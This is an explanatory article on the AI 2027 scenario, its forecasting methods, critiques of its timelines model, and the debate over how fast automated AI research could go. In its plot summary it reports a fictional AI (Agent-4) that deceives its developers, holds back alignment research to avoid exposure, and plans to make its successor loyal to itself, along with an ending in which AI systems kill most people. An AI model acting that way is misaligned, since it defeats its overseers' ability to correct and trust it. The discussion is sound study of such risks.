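# Scenarios in which alignment research falls behind automated AI research

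## What AI 2027 and scenarios like it are

In writing about artificial intelligence (AI), a scenario is a story of one possible future that gives particular months, machines and decisions, so that a reader who disagrees can point to the step where the story goes wrong. One family of scenarios starts when AI companies begin to use their own systems to do AI research. Research that makes the systems more capable then speeds up, while research that would make them trustworthy falls behind or passes to AI systems that may not be trustworthy themselves.

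The central example is *AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean and Scott Alexander published in April 2025. Kokotajlo worked on scenario planning at OpenAI, which he left in 2024, and now directs the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts the future of AI. Lifland has a strong record in forecasting competitions, Larsen came from AI safety research and policy advocacy, and Dean specializes in chip production. On its *About Us* page, the project credits these four with the scenario's content. Alexander, a blogger, rewrote their drafts to make them more engaging.

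### Terms and plot

Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue the goals its developers intend, and not merely to appear to. This is difficult because developers don't write goals directly into a modern AI model. They train a very large neural network on text, examples and rewards, and its behavior comes out of the training. To steer that behavior, a company writes a document of goals and rules and trains the model to follow it. *AI 2027* calls this document the Spec, which is OpenAI's name for its own; Anthropic calls its version the Constitution. The company can watch what the model does, but it cannot yet look inside and confirm that the model has adopted the Spec. In a footnote, *AI 2027* lists three possibilities that good behavior does not rule out: the model may follow the Spec for now as a means to some other goal, it may aim only to appear to follow it, or it may have properly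 adopted the Spec, but only for situations like those in training.

AI models improve through two things, compute and algorithmic progress. Compute is the computing power used to train and run them, measured in individual additions and multiplications (FLOP). GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 flagship model, took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, and *AI 2027* gives its fictional company data centers that can train a model with 10²⁸. Algorithmic progress means better training methods, which get more ability out of the same compute. *AI 2027* attributes roughly half of recent progress to each. Adding many AI researchers directly speeds up only algorithmic progress. In the story, new chips still arrive at their usual pace, so the overall speedup depends on how far better methods can make up for that.

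AI 2027 follows OpenBrain, a fictional American company some months ahead of its rivals, and DeepCent, its Chinese competitor. OpenBrain builds the models Agent-1 to Agent-5, using each to help build the next. China steals Agent-2's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) and so stays close behind. Agent-3 takes over the coding, and OpenBrain's safety staff cannot tell whether it has become more honest or only better at lying. Agent-4 is better than every human at AI research. It is also adversarially misaligned, meaning that it knows its goals differ from its developer's and works against the developer. It holds back on the alignment research that might expose it, and it plans to make Agent-5 loyal to Agent-4. Researchers collect the warning signs in a memo, a whistleblower leaks the memo to the *New York Times*, and in October 2027 a committee of company and government officials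 votes on whether to continue. In the race ending, the committee votes to continue. The AI systems spread through government and the economy, and in 2030 they kill nearly everyone with a bioweapon. In the slowdown ending, OpenBrain goes back to models whose reasoning people can still read in English, and later builds a superintelligence (an AI far better than the best humans at every cognitive task) that obeys the committee. Humanity survives under the control of a very small group.

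### How the authors wrote it

The team wrote the story one period at a time, starting with the period up to mid-2025 and continuing until they reached an ending. They then threw the draft away and started again. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, a podcast interview from August 2026, Lifland dates the first version to early 2024, more than a year before publication. Over 100 people commented on drafts, including dozens of experts in AI governance and technical work.

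About 25 tabletop exercises also informed the text. In each, 8 to 14 people spend four hours playing through the arrival of very capable AI. Play begins in the story's April 2027, when an American company has just built a superhuman coder and China has stolen it. A superhuman coder is an AI that can do any coding task the company's best engineer can, faster and at low cost. The AI Futures Project starts there because it regards that as the last moment in the story that comes close to a robust prediction. The sessions then vary widely. The AI follows human intentions in some games but not in others, Taiwan is sometimes attacked, and a few games have ended in a world war. Since the same starting position leads to such different outcomes, there is little reason to read either published ending as what the project expects in detail.

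The AI 2027 team wrote the race ending first, and they say they followed what seemed most plausible at each step rather than steering toward that outcome. They then went back to the October vote and wrote a second branch, asking what would most likely leave humans in control from the same bad position. That took several attempts. Lifland recalls that they tried for some time to write a version in which alignment needed a long pause and got one, but could not make the geopolitics believable. He says they also wanted two endings because a single one would have made them look more certain than they were.

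*AI 2027* recommends neither of its endings. Its authors think the vote to slow down is better than the vote to race, but they reject many of the other choices in both branches and write that they hope none of it happens. Their advice came later, in *AI 2040* (Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues, 2026), a story of what governments should do instead.

Five research supplements accompany the scenario, on compute, timelines, takeoff (the stretch from automated coding to superintelligence), AI goals and security. Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, argues that they make the project a research-backed contribution rather than just a good story. Lifland told AXRP that they shaped the story to different degrees. The compute forecast existed early and went almost directly into the text. For the AI's goals, the team wrote out competing hypotheses and put the one they found likeliest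 into the story. The timelines and takeoff forecasts came late, when moving the story by a year would have meant extensive rewriting. They influenced the spacing of some milestones, but they mostly explain reasoning the team already had. A flaw in the takeoff model therefore doesn't necessarily invalidate the plot, but the model also gives the plot less independent support than a reader might assume.

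### Scenario and forecast

Unlike a forecast, which spreads probability over many outcomes, a scenario follows one path in detail, and each added detail makes that exact path less likely. Lifland accepts this tradeoff. On the big questions, such as timing, misalignment and the role of government, the team tried to write what they thought most likely, then filled in specifics they knew to be improbable. For instance, they had to give Agent-4 a particular set of goals, and Lifland remembers rating the set they chose at maybe 10% or 20% likely.

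Choosing the most likely event at every step would have made *AI 2027* too calm. Lifland gives the example of an upheaval with a 3% chance of happening in any given month. A writer who always chose the more likely outcome would leave it out every month, yet if the months are independent, the chance that it happens at least once in two years is 1 − 0.97²⁴, or about 52%. Lifland suspects that *AI 2027* still has too few strange events, though he adds that each one gives critics something to laugh at.

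The title also causes confusion because 2027 was the team's mode, the single most likely year, and their medians were later. Suppose an invented forecaster gives 20% to 2027, 15% to 2028, 12% to 2029, 10% to 2030 and the remaining 43% to later years. Her mode is 2027, but her median, the year by which the odds reach at least 50%, is 2030. In Astral Codex Ten's launch post, *Introducing AI 2027*, Alexander reports that Kokotajlo's median for the intelligence explosion (the phase in which AI systems rapidly improve their successors) moved from 2027 to 2028 during the writing, and that other members had medians in the later 2020s or early 2030s. They kept the date because it was still Kokotajlo's mode and because changing it would have been annoying. Alexander suggests treating the story as an 80th-percentile fast case, meaning there is roughly a one in five chance that things move that quickly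 or quicker.

AI 2027 is also much less certain about its second half than its first. Up to the end of 2026, it mostly extends existing trends in compute, algorithms and test scores. From 2027, the AI systems in the story speed up AI research, so past trends are no longer a guide. AI 2027 says events could plausibly run up to five times faster or slower than it describes.

Many readers took the year as a prediction anyway, and in November 2025 the team added a clarification to the website. Kokotajlo repeated the point on X, according to Antena 3's *Sfârșitul vine mai târziu, AI-ul nu va mai distruge lumea în curând*, a Romanian summary of a *Guardian* article from January 2026. The summary also reports two criticisms. Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University whom the AI Futures Project thanks for reviewing the text, dismissed it as a work of fiction, which is a fair label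 for any scenario and does not identify a mistake. Malcolm Murray, who helped write the *International AI Safety Report*, argues more specifically that AI would need many more practical skills for the messy real world, whose inertia will delay any total change in society. Alexander answers that the explosion in *AI 2027* happens inside data centers, before the rest of the economy has changed much. If he is right, Murray's criticism applies more to the later chapters, with their robots and factories, than to the automation of research.

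AI 2027 contains numerical predictions that people can check. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) put measured progress at about 65% of the pace depicted in the scenario, and a preliminary update that July raised this to about 75%. Lifland and Kokotajlo were grading their own work, but they could no longer change the predictions.

### Two ancestors

Kokotajlo used this method before the team formed. He published *What 2026 looks like* (Kokotajlo, 2021) on the forum LessWrong in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT was released. He wrote a history of 2022, then a history of 2023 that assumed the first was true, and continued this way to 2026. He argued that most stories start from an ending and arrange events to reach it, whereas in reality earlier events lead to later ones. He also complained that existing stories of AI catastrophe gave no dates or numbers,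 and he expected the world to diverge quickly from his own version.

It diverged less than he feared. Alexander credits the post with a broadly recognizable picture of the following four years, and *AI 2027* claims several specific hits: models that reason step by step in text, training runs costing $100 million, and sweeping American controls on chip exports. Alexander lists misses as well. The export controls came in 2022, not 2024 as predicted, AI beat humans at the board game Diplomacy three years earlier than predicted, and the predicted wave of AI propaganda did not arrive. Alexander co-wrote the sequel, so he is hardly a neutral judge. The record also covers only the years before AI does much of its own research, which *AI 2027* considers easier to predict.

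The 2021 post, *What 2026 looks like*, already describes a small version of the alignment gap. In its version of 2025, researchers question AI models about whether they are safe and set honeypots, which are staged chances to misbehave. The results are confusing enough to support almost any conclusion. The models also suggest alignment ideas, but nearly all of them are plausible-sounding garbage. The scenario ends in 2026. Kokotajlo had meant to continue it until AI matched humans across the board, but he "chickened out", as he put it in the *AI 2027* launch note that Manuel reposted on the Effective Altruism Forum.

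The other ancestor was a real research program. In July 2023 Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever, who then led alignment work and science at OpenAI, announced a team with a four-year deadline in OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023). Their starting point was that the usual techniques depend on people judging a model's output, and people will not be able to judge systems much smarter than themselves. They therefore proposed to build an automated alignment researcher of roughly human level, run it on vast amounts of compute, and let it work out how to align its successors. Aligning that first researcher would take three steps:

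1. Develop a training method that scales, with AI systems helping people to evaluate tasks too hard for people alone, and study how models carry that supervision over to tasks nobody can check.
2. Validate the result by automating the search for bad behavior and for suspicious internal workings.
3. Stress-test the whole procedure by deliberately training misaligned models and confirming that the techniques catch the worst of them.

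In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain follows this plan by name. It trains Agent-3 with existing methods, tries to verify the result, and then has Agent-3 work on aligning the next model. The training only partly succeeds and the verification is inconclusive, but OpenBrain gives Agent-3 the alignment work anyway.

At OpenAI the plan did not get that far. The company had promised the effort 20% of the compute it had secured by July 2023, spread over four years. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites half a dozen anonymous sources who said that the Superalignment team never received close to that share and that managers routinely refused its requests for extra chips. One source said that nobody had defined whether the promise meant 20% each year, 5% each year, or almost nothing until the fourth year. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions. The team did publish experiments in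 December 2023 on using a weaker model to supervise a stronger one, a technique that *AI 2027* later attributed to OpenBrain. In May 2024 Sutskever and Leike left within days of each other, and OpenAI disbanded the team of about 25 and moved its members to other groups. Leike wrote publicly that his team had sometimes struggled for compute and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Sam Altman, the chief executive, and Greg Brockman, the president, replied that the company had to keep raising its safety work to match each new model, and they emphasized rigorous testing of the models then in development. Kokotajlo resigned in the same period, saying he had gradually lost trust in the leadership's ability to handle the technology responsibly.

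## When AI starts to automate AI research

In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain has a superhuman coder in March 2027. The committee votes on whether to continue seven months later, so this date largely determines how long anyone has to prepare. Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) explain the basis for the date in *Timelines Forecast*. To meet their definition of the milestone, the company must be able to use 5% of its compute to run 30 times as many AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) as it has research engineers. The average agent must also finish coding tasks 30 times faster than the company's best engineer. These tasks include building experiments, but the definition leaves out the research taste needed to decide which experiments are worth building.

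### Extending the time horizon

Lifland and Jurkovic dated the milestone in two ways. The first extends a trend in AI time horizons that METR, a research nonprofit that tests AI systems, published in March 2025. A system has an 80% time horizon of one hour if it succeeds four times in five on tasks that take a skilled person an hour. The forecast starts from the 15-minute horizon of Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Horizons had doubled about every 7 months since 2019 but about every 3.5 months since 2024, and the forecasters chose a doubling time of 4.5 months.

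They then had to guess what time horizon a superhuman coder would need. Jurkovic chose a month and a half of work. Lifland thought six months would be enough if the tasks were real work and the times came from the best engineers. He raised the figure to 10 years on METR's test, with an 80% interval from one month to 1,200 years, because the people METR timed were less expert.

With 2,000 working hours in a year, going from 15 minutes to 10 years is an 80,000-fold increase, or about 16 doublings. At 4.5 months each, these would take until spring 2031. Jurkovic's lower threshold needs 10 doublings, which would take until late 2028. The forecast gets from late 2028 to early 2027 only by also assuming that doublings become quicker by themselves and that AI tools speed up the research behind them.

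### Growth faster than exponential

Lifland gave a 45% chance that each doubling would take as long as the one before, a 45% chance that growth would be superexponential, with each doubling taking 10% less time than the one before, and a 10% chance that doublings would slow down. Lifland and Jurkovic suspected that going from one-month to two-month tasks requires fewer new skills than going from one-day to two-day tasks.

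If the first doubling takes T months, the next takes 0.9T, the one after that 0.81T, and so on. Together, n doublings take

T × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) ÷ 0.1 months.

As n grows, 0.9ⁿ shrinks toward zero and the total approaches 10T. Infinitely many doublings therefore fit into ten times the length of the first. If the first takes 4 months, the limit is 40 months. The forecast's 4.5 months give 45, so the horizon becomes infinite in December 2028. Solving for the horizon H after t months gives

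H(t) = 15 minutes × (1 − t/45)^(−6.58),

where the exponent is log 2 ÷ log 0.9. On this curve, Lifland's 10-year threshold takes 37 months instead of 73, and Jurkovic's takes 29 instead of 45.

*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), a later publication by the same project, gives the original model's results with every setting at Lifland's median. The superhuman coder arrives in January 2027 if each doubling takes less time than the last, and 20 months later, in September 2028, if it doesn't.

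### Adding up the gaps

The second method, which the team preferred, starts from RE-Bench, METR's automatically scored set of AI research engineering tasks. Lifland and Jurkovic estimated when AI would roughly match the best human on five of those tasks. They then listed what such a system would still lack and guessed how long each gap would take to close. The table gives their median guesses, in months of progress at the 2024 pace, alongside those of two professional forecasters from FutureSearch.

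| What the AI must still manage | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Month-long tasks at 80% reliability | 18 | 16 | 12.7 |
| Large, complex codebases | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| Vague goals, with no tests supplied | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
| Several connected projects at once | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
| Skills specific to AI companies | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| The required cost and speed | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 |
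| Anything they had overlooked | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 |

The columns add up to roughly 43, 33 and 75 months, since medians of skewed distributions don't add exactly. The model then shortens these times because AI systems speed up research as they improve. It gave medians of 2028 for Lifland, 2027 for Jurkovic and 2032 for FutureSearch. Their overall medians, which also allow for politics, the economy and other outside factors, were 2030, 2028 and 2033. March 2027 was earlier than all of them, although 2027 was among the most likely years in every model run. In May 2025 Lifland revised his settings after feedback, which made his medians two years later, 2029 on the first method and 2030 on the second.

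### The critique of June 2025

In June 2025 a computational physicist who had worked through the team's code published a critique almost as long as the supplement. The physicist objected, among other things, to the shape of the curve. Many curves are superexponential, and Lifland and Jurkovic had picked one that reaches infinity on a fixed date. Past that date the formula gives meaningless results, such as the complex number −2542 − 11372i for 2030. However, the model stops using the curve once an AI crosses the coder threshold, so it never applies the formula to those dates. The physicist accepted that such a formula could be a fair approximation over a short period, but found little evidence for choosing this one.

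The starting point also has little effect on the forecast's most aggressive curve. On Lifland's settings, cutting the initial horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, a factor of 60 billion, delays the 10-year threshold by only eight months, because the extra doublings still have to fit within the same 45 months. When a Reddit user made this change in the team's code, the most likely arrival date was still mid-2026, but the median slipped to 2035 because the runs without shrinking doublings do depend on the starting point.

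The physicist then questioned the numbers. Lifland and Jurkovic had allowed no uncertainty in the 15-minute starting value or in the 10% rate of shrinkage, though that rate is one of the most important settings. Their argument about long tasks might not apply to AI models that learn from examples, since there are far more tutorials for day-long jobs than for year-long ones. The fast doublings since 2024 might be a one-time gain from training models to act as agents, a possibility METR had raised.

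Other curves fitted METR's data equally well. The physicist drew two, each with three parameters, that were nearly indistinguishable on the 11 existing points. One reached infinity by 2030, and the other gave a horizon of a few months. With so few points, a model with six or nine parameters can produce almost any date, and the physicist preferred METR's plain exponential.

Two more findings came from reading the code. For the second method, the supplement showed a curve fitted to RE-Bench scores, but the simulation used dates the forecasters had chosen instead of the fit. The physicist at first called this a falsehood, then withdrew the word and apologized after finding the chosen dates in a table. The other finding was that the formula for AI's help with research, when run backward to 2022, implies that AI progress in 2025 was already about two-thirds faster than in 2022. Jurkovic's own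 estimate of the speedup from AI tools was 3% to 30%, and that was for algorithmic progress alone.

### What Lifland conceded

Lifland had read the critique for factual errors before it appeared. He accepted parts of it but rejected its broader view of method. He agreed to drop one argument for superexponential growth, which relied on companies releasing models sooner after training, and to make clear that the RE-Bench fit only informed his estimate. By then he had released a new version of the model that allowed uncertainty in the rate of shrinkage. The physicist also objected to a graph that Alexander and Kokotajlo had shared as the scenario's prediction. Lifland generated simulations that reach the superhuman coder in March 2027, compared the graph with them, and agreed that it did not represent the model.

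A bug caused the strange result for 2022 in the backward run, as the team acknowledged in the supplement in December 2025. Suppose AI makes research 1.1 times as fast today and will make it 8.5 times as fast when the superhuman coder arrives. The team meant to interpolate the gain, which grows from 0.1 to 7.5, giving a speed of 1.87 at the halfway point. The code instead interpolated the whole multiplier, giving 3.06. This made Lifland's median about nine months too early. With the intended formula, the multiplier never falls below 1, however far back one runs it.

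*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* makes a general case for forecasting with flawed models. The team acknowledges that only some of its model's settings are based on data and the rest are guesses. But it argues that people have to plan on some view of the future, and that a written model shows where the view came from and lets critics change the numbers. The team doesn't think expert opinion is a safe alternative. In a 2023 survey, AI academics gave a median of either 2047 or 2116 for human-level AI, depending on the definition. This is a good reason to build models, but it doesn't justify any particular curve, and the physicist had the stronger argument about the curve.

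### Later, then earlier again

The December 2025 model replaced the old one. Its main milestone is the automated coder, an AI that can do all of a project's coding without human coders. To compare the two models, the team also ran the new one on the old milestone, the superhuman coder. With Lifland's median settings, the forecast moved back about five years, from January 2027 to December 2031. The delay is a little over three years when measured against the version of the old model in which doubling times don't shrink.

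Changes in how the model handles AI's help before full automation account for about two of the five years. The old model assumed that permanently doubling research speed would double the rate of improvement forever, but each improvement tends to be harder to find than the last. New parameter estimates account for about one more year, slower expected growth in compute and staff for another, and counting the computing power that experiments use for another. The team says these changes shifted its views more than any new evidence did.

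Lifland's own forecast changed less than the model's because he had never fully trusted the old version. He now expected the automated coder in mid-2032, and Kokotajlo expected it in 2030.

The new model has 33 parameters. In February 2026, METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* offered an alternative with eight, which Thomas Kwa built and wrote up in about 15 hours. His main objection to the larger model was that changing one parameter, which determines whether successive doublings shrink, could move its forecast for an automated coder from 2028 to 2049.

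Kwa's version tracks f, the share of AI research tasks that AI can do, and leaves out time horizons. If people do only the remaining tasks, and AI never slows the work down, human labor becomes 1/(1 − f) times as productive. He assumed that f was between 25% and 50% in January 2026, which would make human labor 1.33 to 2 times as productive. As compute and software improve, f rises along an S-shaped curve and never quite reaches 100%. Raising f from 50% to 73% takes 4.5 to 67 times as much effective compute.

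Kwa deliberately left superexponential growth out of his model, and its median date for 99% automation was still around 2032. So the physicist's objections to the curve don't show that automation is far away. But Kwa's inputs are also educated guesses, and he could not test the model against the past because AI did very little AI research before 2025.

Forecasts moved earlier again in 2026. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's by a similar amount. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) shortened their forecasts slightly in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* and conceded much of what the physicist had argued 14 months earlier. They wrote that the time-horizon method has "huge weaknesses". It is unclear what horizon an automated coder would need, or whether any finite horizon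 would be enough, and people disagree sharply about whether the trend is superexponential. They now preferred to extrapolate coding uplift, the speedup that AI gives a company's engineers, and also used revenue growth.

### The scenario against events

Readers can also check the scenario against events. *Checking in on AI-2027*, an outside review, found that the mid-2025 predictions were running about one month late by the end of September 2025, and noted that these were the easiest to verify. Lifland and Kokotajlo graded the scenario more harshly, putting progress at 65% of its pace and later at 75%. If progress had stayed at 65%, the 23 months between publication and the superhuman coder would have become 35, delaying it to March 2028. At 75%, it would arrive in late October 2027.

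The 65% came mostly from benchmark scores and data center construction. Revenue at the leading companies was at 80% of the prediction and later passed it. But the authors estimated that the speedup AI gave to AI research was only 17% of what they had predicted. That speedup drives the second half of the story, so in early 2026 the scenario was furthest behind on its most important prediction.

On November 5, 2026, METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, after four of its researchers had spent 11 weeks at the company. Anthropic keeps its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reported that Anthropic's models' scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of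 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and it attributed most of the acceleration to AI.

Five days later, the AI Futures Project published a new forecast, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026). It used METR's guess that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Since 80% of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7, AI alone would be making progress 1.7 times as fast as before. Lifland and colleagues calculated that this is five months ahead of the scenario. Their model had put the chance of such a pace by November below 4%, even with Kokotajlo's settings, the most aggressive in the group.

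All six authors now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows development. They mean an AI that a company would rather rely on alone than the best human researchers working without AI. Lifland's median had been about 2030. Most of their simple extrapolations give dates between July 2027 and mid-2028. The earliest date, February 2027, comes from keeping only the runs of their existing model that match METR's estimate. This is weak support, because those runs were unlikely under a model that had just failed, and the authors could not say with confidence why it failed.

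The underlying evidence is also hard to judge. METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations. METR also said it would not be surprised by any acceleration from 1.3 to 3 times. At 1.3 times, the same 80% share would put AI's contribution at about 1.2 times. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish as saying that AI is speeding up the company's research but that "it's hard to say exactly how much". In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Zvi puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He thinks some people have overreacted to the report, but also that they should have shortened their timelines months earlier.

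The most direct counterevidence comes from AI companies' own records of everyday work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, published later that month by the writer Ramez Naam, compares these records with the forecasts. AI models succeeded 80% of the time on real tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, even after Naam adjusted the OpenAI figure upward for unclear requests and faulty tools. The original scenario's curve is more than 100 times higher. A fixed gap of that size would matter little, since it is only seven doublings. Naam's more serious point is that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's real-task horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the scenario or METR's trend would suggest.

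People disagree partly because they measure different kinds of task. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* forecast that by the end of 2026 AI would succeed half the time on software jobs that would take a person years or even decades, provided the results are easy to check and the job needs few new ideas. At 90% reliability, it forecast that AI could do jobs that would take a person hours or days. Some AI research jobs are easy to check and need few new ideas, but many are much messier. Naam's data are therefore strong evidence that AI cannot yet replace a company's researchers, but weaker evidence against METR's finding, because people can still finish a project faster by giving AI short pieces of work and checking the results.

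### What a different date changes

Changing the date mainly changes how much time alignment researchers have to prepare. When Kokotajlo moved his median back in December 2025, he still expected "basically the same sequence of events" as in the scenario, perhaps a year or two later. The project's models also keep that order, in which coding comes first, then research taste, then rapid self-improvement. OpenBrain's trouble with Agent-3 begins when it gives research to a system whose honesty it can't verify. A company could make the same mistake in 2032 as in 2027, unless methods for verifying AI systems improve in between.

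OpenAI's Superalignment team set itself a deadline of mid-2027. Under Lifland's December 2025 forecast, researchers would have had about five more years before the automated coder, but nearly all of that time was gone in his November 2026 forecast. Lifland and colleagues wrote then that companies are not on track to align a superhuman AI researcher, and they called for an industry-wide pause.

Extra years might also make the takeoff faster. Companies will have far more compute by the 2030s, and Kokotajlo suspects this could make the takeoff extremely fast once AI can do the research. He therefore isn't sure that a later date should mean a slower takeoff, as the project's model implies because early automation tends to go with a fast takeoff in it.

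## How much faster automated research goes

In the scenario AI 2027, OpenBrain takes nine months to get from its superhuman coder to superintelligence. AI 2027 estimates that human researchers with the same computers would need more than a century. It connects the two figures with a number called the AI research and development (R&D) progress multiplier. Most arguments about the scenario's speed are about how large this multiplier can get.

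### What the multiplier measures

The leading AI company's multiplier compares its algorithmic progress with that of a hypothetical twin, which has the same computers and human staff but may not use AI to speed up its work. If the twin needs five weeks to make the progress that the company makes in one, the multiplier is 5. *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025) adds some conditions. Neither company may add much compute, so the multiplier captures only better methods. The twin may still run experiments on AI models, as human researchers do now. Its staff grows at the historical rate, because a company could otherwise raise its multiplier by firing people. All research time counts, including the wait for experiments to finish.

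The multiplier is a relative speed, so it doesn't show how far progress can go. *AI 2027* gives the example of a model like GPT-4 whose training cost halves every year. At a multiplier of 100, the cost would halve every 3.65 days. But if human researchers would have run out of improvements after 5 to 10 years, the AI would run out after 18 to 37 days.

The table gives the multipliers in the story. The last column adds the effect of compute, which accounts for half of normal progress and keeps growing at its usual pace.

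| Date in the story | State of research at OpenBrain | Multiplier for algorithmic progress | Speedup of all AI progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Agent-1 assists researchers | 1.5 | 1.25 |
| January 2027 | Each researcher manages a team of Agent-2 copies | 3 | 2 |
| March 2027 | Agent-3 takes over the coding | 4 | 2.5 |
| June 2027 | Agent-3 does most of the research | 10 | 5.5 |
| August 2027 | AI dominates the research | 25 | 13 |
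| September 2027 | Agent-4 is better than any human researcher | 50 | 25.5 |

For June, the sum is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 = 5.5, which the story rounds to about 5. OpenBrain makes a year of algorithmic progress every month or so, but its models improve only about half that fast.

Compute also limits the multiplier, because researchers need chips to test their ideas. In September, 300,000 copies of Agent-4 think about 50 times as fast as people. But they speed up algorithmic progress only 50 times, because they are waiting for experiments.

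### From superhuman coder to superintelligence

Turning the multipliers into dates requires an estimate of how much research remains. Kokotajlo and Lifland split the takeoff at four milestones, starting with the superhuman coder. A superhuman AI researcher does the whole job of the best human researcher 30 times faster, and the company can run 30 times as many copies as it has researchers. A superintelligent AI researcher surpasses the company's best human researcher by twice the gap between that person and the median one, on a logarithmic scale. Artificial superintelligence meets a similar standard in every cognitive task, compared with the professionals in each field.

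For each gap, they guessed how long people would need to cross it without AI help or more compute. They then used the multipliers to convert that time into calendar time.

| Milestone | Multiplier on arrival | Human-only time to the next milestone | Median simulated time to the next | Date in the story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | 5 | 4 years, with a 15% chance of none | 0.3 years | March 2027 |
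| Superhuman AI researcher | 25 | 19 years | 0.3 years | August 2027 |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | 250 | 95 years | 0.16 years | November 2027 |
| Artificial superintelligence | 2,000 | – | – | December 2027 |

The superhuman coder's multiplier is 5 here but 4 in the story, one of several small mismatches between the two texts.

Take the 19 years between the superhuman and the superintelligent AI researcher. At a constant multiplier of 25, the work would take nine months, and at 250 it would take four weeks. The multiplier climbs from one to the other during the work, so the answer lies in between. If it grows by the same ratio with each equal piece of work, a gap of H human-only years takes

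(H ÷ A) × (1 − A ÷ B) ÷ ln(B ÷ A)

calendar years, where A is the multiplier at the start and B the multiplier at the end. With H = 19, A = 25 and B = 250, this comes to 0.76 × 0.9 ÷ 2.30, or 0.30 years. The formula also reproduces the simulation's 0.16 years for the last gap. For the gap after the superhuman coder it gives 0.4 years. The simulated median is lower because it includes the 15% chance that the first superhuman coder is already a superhuman researcher.

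Kokotajlo and Lifland derived the 19 years from a rule about diminishing returns. They assumed that building an AI equal to the company's median researcher takes about 10 years of total human research, and that matching the best researcher takes 5 more. Going from 10 to 15 years is 0.58 of a doubling. The next milestone is twice as big a jump, so it needs 1.17 doublings, which take the total from 15 years to almost 34, an increase of 19. If the jump from median to best took 10 years instead of 5, the same calculation would give 60.

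Their 80% interval for how long humans alone would need to close the last gap runs from 2.4 years to a million, though they think the upper end is probably too high. If the superhuman coder arrives in March 2027, their median date for superintelligence is April 2028, with an interval from June 2027 to beyond 2100.

The forecast is especially sensitive to the later speed multipliers. If research never went more than 25 times as fast as people could manage alone, the gap after the superhuman AI researcher would last nine months and the next gap nearly four years. The takeoff would last about five years instead of one, even with every other guess unchanged.

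### Faster coding and the rest of the work

Critics went first to the multiplier of 5 for the superhuman coder. Amdahl's law, from a 1967 paper on computers with several processors, gives the gain when only part of a job becomes faster. If a share p of the work goes s times as fast and the rest takes as long as before, the whole job speeds up by

1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p ÷ s).

Coders who work 30 times as fast would speed up research fourfold, as in the story, only if coding made up 78% of the work. If coding were half of the work, they would make research 1.9 times as fast, and even instant coding would only double its speed.

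Steve Newman makes a similar argument in *When Decades Become Days*, a Second Thoughts essay on the scenario's assumptions. His study of software engineering found that engineers spend much of their time on things other than writing code. Progress also depends on chips and data, so making people five times as productive would speed it up by much less than five times. He concludes that a fivefold gain requires AI to automate far more than 80% of AI research, or to help in other ways, such as choosing better experiments.

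Kokotajlo and Lifland estimated a fivefold speedup in research by assuming that coding would go about 100 times as fast and asking what a company would do with the extra labor, not by counting coding hours. Companies now spread their chips over many projects because any one team leaves them idle while it writes code. With nearly instant coding, a company could put all its chips behind its most valuable project for a while, which they guess would speed up research by 1.5 to 3 times. They guess that smaller experiments would multiply the speed by another 1.2 to 2. Reducing waste would multiply it by the same amount, since the AI can check each experiment for bugs and stop it as soon as the result is clear. More elaborate experiments would multiply it by 1.1 to 1.5. But copies of one AI share the same blind spots, which might reduce the gain by up to a fifth. Multiplying these guesses gives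 5.8, which they rounded down to 5.

Most of these gains come from learning more with the same chips, which Amdahl's law leaves out when it counts only working time. If coding is half of the work and goes 30 times as fast, research as a whole still goes 4 times as fast if the company also learns about twice as much from each unit of other work. In their reply to the law, Kokotajlo and Lifland imagine a more extreme case, in which an AI is no faster at running experiments but far better at choosing them. Running experiments takes half of researchers' time, yet progress could still more than double because each experiment is worth more.

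Newman had tried out his objection on the forum LessWrong, with an example of 200 activities that each make up at least 0.1% of AI research. If AI is superhuman at 190 of them and no help with the other 10, research can go at most 100 times as fast, because those 10 are at least 1% of the work. A commenter answered that a superhuman AI researcher by definition has no such weaknesses, and that even if it were only as good as people at those 10 activities, it would do them 30 times as fast.

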